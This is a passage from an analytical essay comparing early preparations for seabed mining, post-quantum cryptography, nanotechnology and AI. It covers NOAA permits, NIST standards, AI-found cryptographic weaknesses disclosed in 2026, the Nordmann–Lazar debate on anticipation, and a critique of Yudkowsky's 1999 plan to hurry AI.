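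NOAA has not yet granted a permit to mine. In June 2026 it found a second company's exploration application in "substantial compliance" with the act, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026). In August it published The Metals Company's combined application for an exploration licence and a mining permit. The company expects an answer by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that NOAA had withheld documents that the act requires it to make public. The Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups suing, describes the complaint in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

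The administration is also leasing seabed in American waters, which is separate from the Authority's international seabed. In November 2026 a company bid $6 million for exploration rights to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Ten days later Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026) reported that a federal court had halted the government's Pacific plans because regulators had not assessed the risk to endangered species.

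The United States argues that Part XI, which covers the international seabed, is a contract among its members, and that because it never joined, it keeps the older freedom of the high seas. The Authority's members reject this and say that nobody may mine the Area except through the Authority. In July they discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court the Convention created, for a legal opinion, but could not agree on whether to ask or what to ask.

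The Chamber was already handling a related dispute. In January 2026 the Authority asked all its contractors whether they were meeting their obligations, and NORI and a sister company sponsored by Tonga sued over the inquiry. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) identifies these as the first contentious cases brought before the Chamber. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to explain its questions properly and told both sides not to make the dispute worse. Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract. Greenpeace objects that the group is using data collected under the Authority's contracts to support its American application, while the same contracts keep competitors out.

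### Which parts lasted?

The common-heritage principle has lasted, at least among the states that accepted it. No member at the July 2026 meeting disputed the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining in the Area, though they disagree about nearly everything else. The institution and its exploration rules also survived, and the court was already in place when somebody eventually sued. Diplomats might have struggled to create any of this later, because by 2026 they would have had to ask companies with ships, surveys and investors to give up a freedom they were about to use.

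The economic provisions failed before anyone could use them. The production ceiling, the technology rules and the compulsory funding all depended on a rich industry arriving within a few years, and because of them major industrial states withheld their support from the Convention for over a decade. The exception is the reserved sites, which would be worth having if mining ever became profitable. Contractors have been setting them aside for the Enterprise since before the Authority opened, but applications under the American act now overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of them.

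The parts that survived are not good evidence of foresight, because the drafters cared at least as much about the parts that didn't. The 1994 revision also worked partly because the industry was late. Had mining begun in 1985, investors, and perhaps an Enterprise, would have had reasons to defend the old terms. In this case general principles outlasted detailed terms, but the other cases are needed to judge how far that holds for other technologies.

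### Did the early law protect the seabed?

The drafters knew very little about what lived on the deep seabed. Scientists discovered the animal communities around deep-sea hot springs in 1977, four years into the conference. Article 145 of the Convention requires the Authority to adopt rules that protect the marine environment from harmful effects, and leaves it to work out what those effects are.

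That vagueness has probably helped. In 2012 the Authority closed nine large areas of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone to mining, and it has since added four more. Nobody could have chosen those areas in 1982. Contractors must also study the life in their own areas, so they have paid for research that few governments would have funded. The Authority's technical commission reported in July 2026 that some of the studies were excellent, but that many contractors needed to explain better how theirs would help assess the damage from mining.

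The delay has also produced evidence that the drafters could not have had. In 2025 Daniel Jones and colleagues published a study in Nature of the tracks that a test machine left in the zone in 1979. After 44 years the tracks were still clearly visible, and although some animals had returned, others had not recovered.

But the Convention assumes that mining will happen. The Authority exists to organise it, and would earn money from it. Nauru argues that the Convention gives no basis for an indefinite moratorium. The two-year clause also let one government press for mining rules regardless of the state of the science. In 2025, President Surangel Whipps Jr. of Palau said that members were writing regulations "atop a foundation of scientific uncertainty", contrary to Article 145 (quoted in allAfrica's *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action*).

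On balance, the early law has helped so far, though less than the poor economics of nodules. Without it, companies would have needed permission only from their own governments, and the states that want a pause would have had no vote. The United States gives some idea of that alternative. Its 1980 act requires NOAA to consider environmental harm, but the decision belongs to that one agency, and the president has told it to hurry. The early law's protection would be much weaker if the American route succeeds, because the Authority can't inspect a mine it did not license, and other governments might then offer their own companies similar terms.

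## Can a preparation pay off against a threat it was not built for?

Cryptographers have spent decades preparing for a quantum computer that they expect will one day break the encryption protecting most of the internet. Like the diplomats who wrote the seabed treaty, they prepared for something that has not arrived. They have had official replacements for that encryption since 2024. In December 2026 the replacements became urgent for another reason: researchers testing AI models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use.

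### Public-key encryption and Shor's algorithm

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and recipient use the same secret key, so they must share it first. Public-key encryption removes the need to share a secret. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. The owner of a private key can also sign a document or software update with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

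The first fully practical system was RSA, which its inventors published in 1978. In a toy version, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with the number 7. To send the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the seventh power (16,384), divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. The recipient's private number is 3, so the recipient cubes 16 to get 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

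Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private number. Real keys use a product of about 600 digits or more, and nobody knows a practical way to factor a number that large on an ordinary computer.

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor the large numbers used in encryption keys by finding a repeating pattern. If you divide the powers of 5 by 33, the remainders repeat in a cycle of ten: 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1. The remainder halfway through this cycle is 23. The numbers just below and above it, 22 and 24, share the factors 11 and 3 with 33, and knowing those factors breaks the key. For a 600-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once, and Shor found a way to make the wrong cycle lengths cancel out.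 A variant of his method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer family of systems with shorter keys.

### Why start decades early?

A spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when a suitable machine exists. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca put the resulting deadline as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and the machine is *z* years away, then some data will be exposed whenever

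*x* + *y* > *z*

A hospital that must protect its records for 25 years, and needs ten years to replace its systems, is already late if a quantum computer that can break its encryption is less than 35 years away. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's classified networks, wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. By Mosca's reckoning, the NSA was probably already late when Shor published his algorithm. Most people have much less to lose. Bellovin, for example, isn't worried about someone reading his shopping history in 75 years.

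Replacing cryptography also takes a long time. In 2005 the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later some of its partners still hadn't, and the agency told them not to spend much on it because they would soon have to move again, to algorithms that could resist a quantum computer. The Record's *UK agency warns post-quantum cryptography migration will be 'very complicated'* describes critical infrastructure systems that can't make this second move at all because they can't run the more demanding software.

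### The search for a replacement

In 2006, researchers met in Leuven, Belgium, for the first international conference on post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Ten years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers worldwide to submit designs and attack each other's. It accepted 69 entries for the first round.

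Some of the candidates failed late in NIST's competition. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that NIST had just advanced to a further round, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both schemes had survived years of expert scrutiny, and neither attack needed a quantum computer. The competition had worked, since NIST had not yet standardised either scheme, but the failures were a reason for caution about the remaining candidates.

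SIKE's failure also vindicated a precaution that Google and Cloudflare took in 2019. When they tested SIKE on live web traffic, they used it only in a hybrid, which combines an old and a new scheme so that an attacker has to break both. Elliptic-curve cryptography therefore still protected the traffic.

NIST published its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to sign data. The security of both depends on the difficulty of finding the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The third, SLH-DSA, is a slower signature scheme that uses different mathematics.

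Governments then set dates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to make high-priority upgrades between 2028 and 2031 and finish all upgrades by 2035. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to protect their most important civilian systems with post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a law firm's summary. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives 2035 as the date for everything else. The White House estimated in 2024 that the federal move would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems.

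### How close is the machine?

As of late 2026, no quantum computer can break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography at the key sizes people use. Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine several physical qubits into a single, more reliable "logical" qubit. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation that autumn with 70 logical qubits. *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (Quantum.world, 2026) describes a November trial in which Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used 12 logical qubits but did not show that the whole computation could tolerate faults.

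Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a common size of RSA key would take about 1,400 logical qubits and several billion operations. Hughes (2026) reports in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* that Quantinuum has reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. If steps failed at that rate, a calculation with a billion steps would still go wrong about 5,000 times.

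But the estimated number of physical qubits required has also fallen. Gidney and a colleague put it at 20 million in 2019, and by 2025 Gidney had cut the estimate to under a million through better methods alone. Bellovin notes that predictions still vary widely on when a big enough machine will exist, or whether one ever will.

### The discoveries of 2026

AI had already contributed to the contest in July, when researchers at Anthropic used its model Claude to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme being considered for a later standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stressed that the attack affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was halfway through choosing new ones.

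On 2 December, the NSA urged the operators and suppliers of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

Britain had heard about the discovery through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, but wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

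Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies are withholding their methods. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

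Outsiders have tried to infer from the NSA's advice what the discovery affects. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that some widely used elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency had recommended larger keys before the discovery. Hurst added that system operators should respond the same way whoever is right.

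### Are the replacements safe?

On 30 November, in the same week that the weaknesses in current encryption came to light, Anthropic published an AI-found quantum algorithm for some problems involving structured lattices, the type used in the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of academic and industry cryptographers, examined the algorithm before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the algorithm does not break the standards. Attacking even their smallest versions with it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits, and known attacks require much less computation.

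The result means that enlarging each structured part of the lattice would improve security against a quantum computer much more slowly than experts had believed. The standards get their extra security by using more parts of the same size, so the finding doesn't directly apply to them. The panel still expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but it isn't known whether an improvement would reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

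NIST (2026) assessed the lattice papers and announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It also called for a faster transition and for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. Valsorda found the papers somewhat reassuring because they suggest that AI companies have been attacking the new standards and have found nothing worse. That is reasonable for now, but Rainbow and SIKE also looked sound until somebody found a way to break them.

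### A replacement, or the ability to replace?

An organisation can prepare for a broken algorithm by adopting a particular replacement, such as ML-KEM, or by building its systems so that it can change any algorithm quickly, which engineers call cryptographic agility. Agility requires an up-to-date list of where the organisation uses encryption, software that reaches every algorithm through one common interface, and hardware with room for larger keys. An engineer can then change the algorithm in one place instead of in thousands of programs.

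So far, the events of 2026 have mainly benefited people who had adopted post-quantum encryption. Whitehouse said that it already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. An organisation that could switch algorithms with ease but had no approved alternative would have had nothing to switch to, much like the NSA's partners in 2015. A good alternative takes years to produce. NIST needed eight, mostly because people had to spend that long trying to break the candidates.

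This was only partly luck. To resist Shor's algorithm, designers had to abandon factoring and elliptic curves, so a newly discovered flaw in either was unlikely to affect their designs. Hardly anyone would have paid for such a change without the quantum threat. The NSA had been steering people towards elliptic curves until it started worrying about quantum computers.

The preparation for quantum computers still fits the new threat imperfectly. Officials put key agreement ahead of signatures because a future quantum computer could decrypt old recordings but could not go back and forge a signature that had already been checked. If an attacker can exploit the new weaknesses with an ordinary computer, signatures can be forged now, and the signature work that officials scheduled last becomes urgent. Valsorda has already moved it up. A new algorithm also cannot protect messages recorded before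 the switch.

Agility would matter more if the next flaw turned up in lattices. The organisations that had moved fastest would then be the most exposed, and they would have few alternatives to switch to. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that both of the main US standards belong to the same mathematical family and that NIST has not finished the backup for key agreement. Hybrids help, but many now in use pair ML-KEM with one of the elliptic curves that Valsorda suspects, so the older half may give less protection than it seemed to. The review group recommended agile systems and hybrids, and strongly urged standards bodies to approve a wider range of designs, including less efficient ones.

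Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, goes further and treats agility as the real measure of readiness. That is good advice for handling the next flaw, but a system that accepts many algorithms may accept a bad one. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using deliberately weak encryption from the 1990s, which engineers had left in place for compatibility. Agility therefore has to include removing old algorithms as well as adding new ones.

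It is also largely untested, because nobody has yet had to replace a major post-quantum standard in a hurry, and the current switch began years ago with plenty of warning. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade, and blames the panic on the lack of solid public information. Even the agencies that know the details have reacted differently. The NSA wants its operators to speed up at once, while the NCSC has kept its 2030 date for the highest-priority systems. Until the details are public, outsiders can't tell how much damage the replacements have prevented.

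## What does preparing for the wrong future cost?

By December 2026, post-quantum encryption was already protecting internet traffic against a threat that nobody had in mind when cryptographers began developing the encryption. Critics of early preparation doubt that many cases end so well. More than the expense, they worry that preparing for a technology that may never come can make people worse at dealing with the technologies they already have.

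### From "if" to "then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann, a critic of nanoethics, gave the best-known version of this argument in *If and Then* (2007). He describes a way of reasoning that starts with a possibility and ends with a duty. One example is that if molecular manufacturing becomes possible within 20 to 50 years, then people must prepare for an age of global abundance and a new kind of economy. This treats a guess about engineering as a fact that demands attention now.

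Nordmann's clearest example is ageing. If doctors could ever stop people ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts drop the condition and treat anyone who questions the research as already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. They thereby assert a moral duty to support the work without any evidence that it is feasible.

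People can drop the "if" from a prediction by extending a trend. In 2002, patients using a brain–computer interface could send 2 bits of information a minute, and about four years later they could send 40 bits, or five letters, a minute. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, they might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. People can also drop the "if" by reversing the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that anyone who assumes there will be no human-level AI in 2050 is making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding that biologists offer absolute proof of evolution.

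Later developments have weakened both of Nordmann's examples. In 2023, American researchers reported brain implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at up to 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal conversation. Bostrom's refusal to rule out human-level AI also looks much more sensible now. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and people used the same reasoning about molecular manufacturing, which hasn't arrived. The reasoning therefore doesn't help anyone decide which technologies to take seriously. That requires evidence about feasibility. Nordmann contrasts these debates with the one about global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

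Nordmann also argues that moral attention is scarce, and that people who give it to implausible futures neglect current developments. In 2007 these included deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes already altered patients' movements and moods, and new materials that might matter as much as plastics had.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, who defended anticipatory ethics for AI in 2025, replies that attention is not a fixed quantity. Campaigning on one issue may increase or reduce attention to another, and only evidence can show which. Lazar adds that a future risk might be morally more serious than a present one, and that nobody can find out without examining it.

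Lazar is probably right about public attention, but a research centre's budget is fixed. Arizona State's nanotechnology centre made almost exactly the trade-off Nordmann feared when it kept human enhancement rather than equity and safety, though it later brought equity back.

### Can people anticipate without predicting?

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann later came to doubt that good preparation needs a picture of the future. Firefighters train for an airliner crashing into a nuclear power plant without having to imagine a different era, because aircraft and power plants exist and accidents happen.

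People in a society with mind-reading machines would have absorbed the machines into their lives and might judge them by values that nobody holds today. Nordmann thinks it is paternalistic to judge on their behalf, and an illusion to suppose that anyone can steer history in this way. Focusing too much on the future can also make people overlook the present. Fracking was an old idea, but it surprised energy policymakers because they expected change to come from the latest science.

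Guston had already warned that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help to perpetuate present injustices. Urueña answers in more detail, arguing that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. Some anticipation does try to predict the future or plan a route to a chosen one, but people can also explore several futures to see how differently things might go, or examine a promoter's vision to find out what it assumes. Nordmann approves of thought experiments and of assessing promoters' visions, and Urueña would count both as anticipation, so to that extent they disagree only about what the word means.

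They still disagree about whether it is safe to label a scenario a "possible future". Nordmann expects the label to give that scenario an advantage over every alternative. Energy policy offers some support for this. Aykut, Demortain and Benbouzid (2019), in *The Politics of Anticipatory Expertise*, cite a study which found that an early global energy forecast limited the policies officials could conceive of. But they also describe how activists in the 1970s used new modelling techniques to propose different energy futures for France and Germany. Countering a dominant forecast with rival ones seems more practical than having no forecasts.

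Lazar would instead limit how far ahead people look. Lazar's "technological horizon" covers the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from today's technology and institutions. Within it, people ask which hazards and opportunities would follow if existing systems gained some plausible new ability in a society much like the present one. They don't have to predict what will happen overall. Beyond the horizon, they have few facts to constrain their guesses and no actual system to adjust.

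Lazar thinks that anticipation is most worthwhile under four conditions:

- The technology is advancing quickly.
- Discoveries may reach the public soon after researchers make them.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- Somebody can still influence which outcome occurs.

The horizon explains some of the historical record. After Dolly, lawmakers knew what method a cloner would use, and after 1994 cryptographers knew which mathematical problems a quantum computer could solve. In 1986, by contrast, nobody could say what chemistry an assembler would use. But people can know enough about a technology to discuss its hazards sensibly and still be decades wrong about when they will face them. Seabed mining was well inside the horizon by the late 1970s, and the industry still did not arrive when the diplomats expected.

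### Does worry help the promoters?

Nordmann noticed that even critics who reject a future with moral outrage make it more believable, because they argue as though it were coming. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for criticism like this, which takes promoters' boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. A company that claims its advertisements can control people's behaviour may not object when a critic repeats the claim. Lazar accuses the writer Shoshana Zuboff of roughly this mistake. Zuboff warned in 2020 that technology companies were learning to control people remotely, but research has found that finely targeted advertising has modest effects, if any.

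People can also mistake the existence of a debate for evidence. Nordmann quotes a 2006 Guardian article predicting that within 30 years people would expect to live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. The journalist assured readers that this was not far-fetched, because it was the most conservative scenario under discussion. Nordmann points out that the assessment did not draw on any cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

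Lazar answers that an ethicist can work out what would follow from a new ability without promoting it or promising that anyone will achieve it. Calling something "hype" also doesn't refute evidence that the technology is improving. This is a good defence of careful papers, but journalists and politicians may repeat the papers' conclusions and leave out the conditions.

Alarm can also hurt a technology's promoters. The warning about grey goo exaggerated what the technology could do and, if Drexler was right, held back research on it. The warning may still have helped the wider field by making nanotechnology famous, though the federal research programme was already in preparation.

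### Rules that misfire and stick

A misguided law can stay in force for decades, long after a misguided debate would have ended. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) oppose detailed early rules because technology is hard to predict and governments "have historically been terrible at it". Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress's attempt to get ahead of home taping. The spread of personal computers made the act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

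Congress correctly expected people to go on copying music at home, but it was wrong about the equipment they would use. Its law about taping was a poor fit for a general-purpose machine that could copy music along with everything else. The drafters of Britain's 1990 clause on cloning made the same kind of mistake. Winter and Bullock think the American government did better with the early internet, which it mostly left alone.

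Congress's target date for fusion and the seabed treaty's nickel formula support the claim, but two examples can't show how well governments forecast in general, especially when they were chosen to make the point. Private companies also spent money because they expected a seabed mining boom, so governments may be no worse at forecasting than anyone else. But governments' mistakes matter more, because a company can drop a bad plan quickly, while a legislature has to find the time and the votes to repeal a bad law.

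The harm from a mistaken rule varies enormously. If computers escaped the 1992 act, the main loss was whatever protection Congress had hoped to provide. The economic terms of the seabed treaty kept major industrial states out of it for over a decade. Winter and Bullock attribute far greater harm to the regulation of nuclear power. They think it made nuclear power too expensive to replace dirtier fuels, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from the resulting air pollution. This is an argument against excessively strict rules more than early ones, since reactors already existed when regulators tightened the requirements.

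Winter and Bullock describe defenders of anticipatory governance as optimists about regulators' ability to predict technology. Those defenders can reply that Guston recommends practising on many futures because nobody can predict the right one. Early rules can also allow for error. The American bioethics commission wanted its cloning ban to expire after a few years, and the Foresight Guidelines were easy to rewrite because they had never become law. Winter and Bullock accept that some anticipation is unavoidable, and even their own proposal, to build up the government's expertise before regulating, depends on a prediction that very powerful AI may come.

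### Do false alarms discredit later warnings?

A failed forecast might also make people ignore the next one, even if it is right. The evidence for this in the present cases is thin and mixed. At least one satirist has used an old forecast of a nanotechnology disaster to mock requests for AI safety funding, so opponents do remember such failures. It is much harder to find an official who refused to act on a sound warning because of an earlier false one.

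Promoters often recover from failed forecasts. Fusion's missed target dates did not stop investors from backing Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Nordmann recalls that people once hoped to live forever through cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, which most people thought ludicrous. The same hope became respectable again when enthusiasts attached it to nanotechnology. But these were promises, and people may forgive a broken promise more easily than a false alarm that left them worse off.

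A miss should still reduce trust in the person who made the forecast. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to a forecaster who puts the chance of a disaster by a certain date at 70% and a sceptic who puts it at 1%. If the date passes without a disaster, the forecaster had given that outcome a 30% chance and the sceptic 99%. The reader's credence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.99), or about 23%. This is a serious loss of trust, but it doesn't refute the forecaster, and it has little bearing on someone else's forecast about a different technology.

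Forecasts of human extinction are also hard to judge by their outcomes, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Every such forecast on record has either failed or remains open. A fairer test is whether the forecast's earlier steps happened on time, since people can check those before the predicted extinction.

### The case for hurrying AI

The satirist was mocking a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In March 1999 Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it", in words preserved in a mailing-list reply. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. He thought 2020 was a realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human intelligence, which would be too late to prevent the war.

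Yudkowsky did consider precautions for nanotechnology itself. In *Major Technologies*, he suggested that researchers at Zyvex, a company working on assemblers, work in groups of three and take the best available truth tests. But he thought trying to slow the technology would only let a hostile government get it first, which left the option of speeding up AI.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out how to reach the Singularity, meaning the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. Yudkowsky estimated that, if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020, and the copying of human minds into computers in 2040. He thought the copying of minds was too far behind to overtake nanotechnology, but that AI, only about ten years behind, would respond well to investment. He therefore proposed finishing AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

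The deadline affected his views on policy. Yudkowsky wanted supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI, or to "evade those regulations if they are successful", and thought that awkward laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. He also wrote that people could not afford to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". In another post from March 1999, he preferred the risk of a superhuman AI to that of "ravenous goo", because the AI might turn out to be benevolent, while the goo would certainly kill everyone.

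His opponent, who posted as den Otter, replied that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology and underestimated an intelligence that no human could predict. Den Otter was willing to sacrifice almost anything to delay such an AI. Another participant had never found grey goo plausible, because even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle and would take humans a very long time to design.

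Hurrying AI makes sense only if it reduces the danger from nanotechnology by more than it increases the danger from AI. Suppose nanotechnology has a 70% chance of killing everyone unless AI arrives first and prevents it, and rushing adds ten percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone. Rushing then looks worthwhile. But if the chance of a nanotechnology disaster is really 2%, rushing is a serious mistake, because it adds ten percentage points of risk to remove at most two.

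Nobody in 1999 had a reliable way to choose between 70% and 2%. Yudkowsky himself warned in his rules against trusting this kind of calculation when small changes in the assumptions would change the advice. Yet he moved his date for nanotechnology from 2015, in a July 1999 post, to 2010 or earlier in the plan.

Bostrom made a better version of the argument in 2002. A superintelligence could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make a superintelligence safe. If both are coming, it may be better for the superintelligence to come first. This is a reasonable argument about the order of arrival, but it supports hurrying to build a superintelligence only if there is good evidence that nanotechnology is close. There wasn't, and the forecast failed, since nobody has built an assembler as of the end of 2026.

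The plan probably did little to speed up AI. Yudkowsky thought about $100,000 would be enough to start, and he later became one of the best-known opponents of building superhuman AI. His writing may have had more influence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it. If Altman is even partly right, this is stronger evidence for criti-hype than anything in the history of nanotechnology.

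### The cost of not preparing

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake of expecting too little. Winter and Bullock point out that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall. The industry kept growing at about 25% a year. At that rate, an industry grows more than ninefold in ten years, so anyone who planned for a steady market would have been badly unprepared.

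Waiting for certainty is especially risky when preparation is slow. Winter and Bullock argue that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write suitable legal powers. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late for a moderate response to be enough. It may then have to choose between doing nothing and passing a hasty law. British ministers faced that choice in 2001, when a court ruling left human cloning unregulated.

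A warning can also look wrong because people listened to it. Lazar's example is machine-learning systems that help make decisions about people. Researchers showed early that careless use of these systems would discriminate against minorities, proposed remedies, and argued that developers should not release systems whose bias they could not repair. So far the harm has been less severe than a reader of that research might have feared, and Lazar gives the researchers much of the credit.

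That is plausible, but we would see the same facts if the researchers had exaggerated. The absence of cloned children is ambiguous in the same way. The best evidence would come from comparing organisations that heeded a warning with similar ones that ignored it. If only those that ignored it got into trouble, the warning was probably right.

Sometimes the danger arrives and shows that a precaution was worthwhile. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE only in a hybrid with a second layer of encryption, which looked wise once researchers had broken SIKE. If nobody had found the flaw, the second layer would probably have looked like a waste of computing time.

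## Which preparations kept their value, and what did they have in common?

A single precaution, such as the second layer of encryption that covered for SIKE, can pay off by luck. Comparing many preparations gives a better idea of what makes them last. The preparations for the five technologies differed greatly in whether anyone used them, whether they would have existed anyway, and what they cost while people waited:

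| Preparation | Assumption that failed | Later use | Would it have existed anyway? | Cost of waiting (upkeep and harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology: Foresight Guidelines | Engineers would soon need rules for assemblers | None on a real assembler | No | Some meetings and one author's time |
| Nanotechnology: safety research on nanomaterials | None, as the materials were already on sale | Workplace guidance and a shared vocabulary | Mostly | Ordinary research budgets covered it |
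| Cloning: Britain's 1990 clause | A cloner would start with an embryo | None, as it missed the method that arrived | No | Almost no upkeep, but Britain wrongly seemed protected |
| Cloning: Britain's embryo licensing | Every embryo would come from fertilisation | Research cloning and mitochondrial replacement | Yes, because of IVF | Small, as the regulator had IVF to supervise |
| Cloning: bans on cloned babies | Somebody would soon be able to clone a child | Some also covered gene editing; deterrence unclear | No | Little upkeep, some limits on stem-cell research |
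| Fusion: 1980 plan for a plant by 2000 | Money was the only obstacle, and Congress would provide it | None for the timetable | No | Missed targets, but the extra money never came |
| Fusion: plasma research and training | A power plant would follow by 2000 | Private companies build on both | Partly | Almost $10 billion by 1993 |
| Fusion: general rules for radioactive material | None about fusion | Basis of the proposed federal fusion rule | Yes | Small, as the rules had many other users |
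| Seabed: economic terms of 1982 | A rich industry would arrive within years | Almost none, as a 1994 treaty overrode most of them | No | Major industrial states stayed out for over a decade |
| Seabed: common-heritage principle and the Authority | Mining would soon begin | Exploration contracts and 13 protected areas | Probably not | About $15 million a year |
| Encryption: post-quantum standards | Progress in quantum machines would give the warning | Protection against the weaknesses disclosed in 2026 | Hardly | Eight years of testing, and $7.1 billion for the US federal switch |

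Six of the eleven preparations clearly kept some value. But three of those six (the safety research on nanomaterials, the embryo licensing and the rules for radioactive material) served other purposes and would have existed even if nobody had worried about assemblers, clones or fusion plants. A preparation that is useful before the technology arrives is usually one that somebody had another reason to build, so people who were worried about the future deserve little credit for it. They can improve it, though, as the British Parliament did in 2008 when it extended embryo licensing to embryos made by any method.

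### What might explain the difference?

The most obvious explanation is that these preparations were useful before the technology arrived. Britain's embryo regulator had regular work overseeing IVF for more than twenty years before anyone could grow a cloned human embryo long enough to be useful. An office with work to do keeps its staff and budget, and finds some of its mistakes while they still do little harm. But post-quantum encryption doesn't fit this explanation, because it gave users no everyday benefit that they would notice, and they adopted it purely as insurance.

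General rules also kept their value fairly well. The common-heritage principle outlasted the nickel formula, and Britain's licensing system outlasted its clause on cloning. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi 2026) argues that the Law of the Sea Convention's general duties on pollution are separable from its bargain over mining. This is a legal argument and not a court ruling, but if it is right, customary law requires the United States to prevent harm and assess it in advance, even though the country refused to join the Convention because of its detailed terms.

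Yet the Foresight Guidelines' central rule, against replicators that can copy themselves in the wild, is very general, and nobody has had a use for it. ML-KEM is a very specific piece of mathematics, and it has kept its value better than almost any other preparation.

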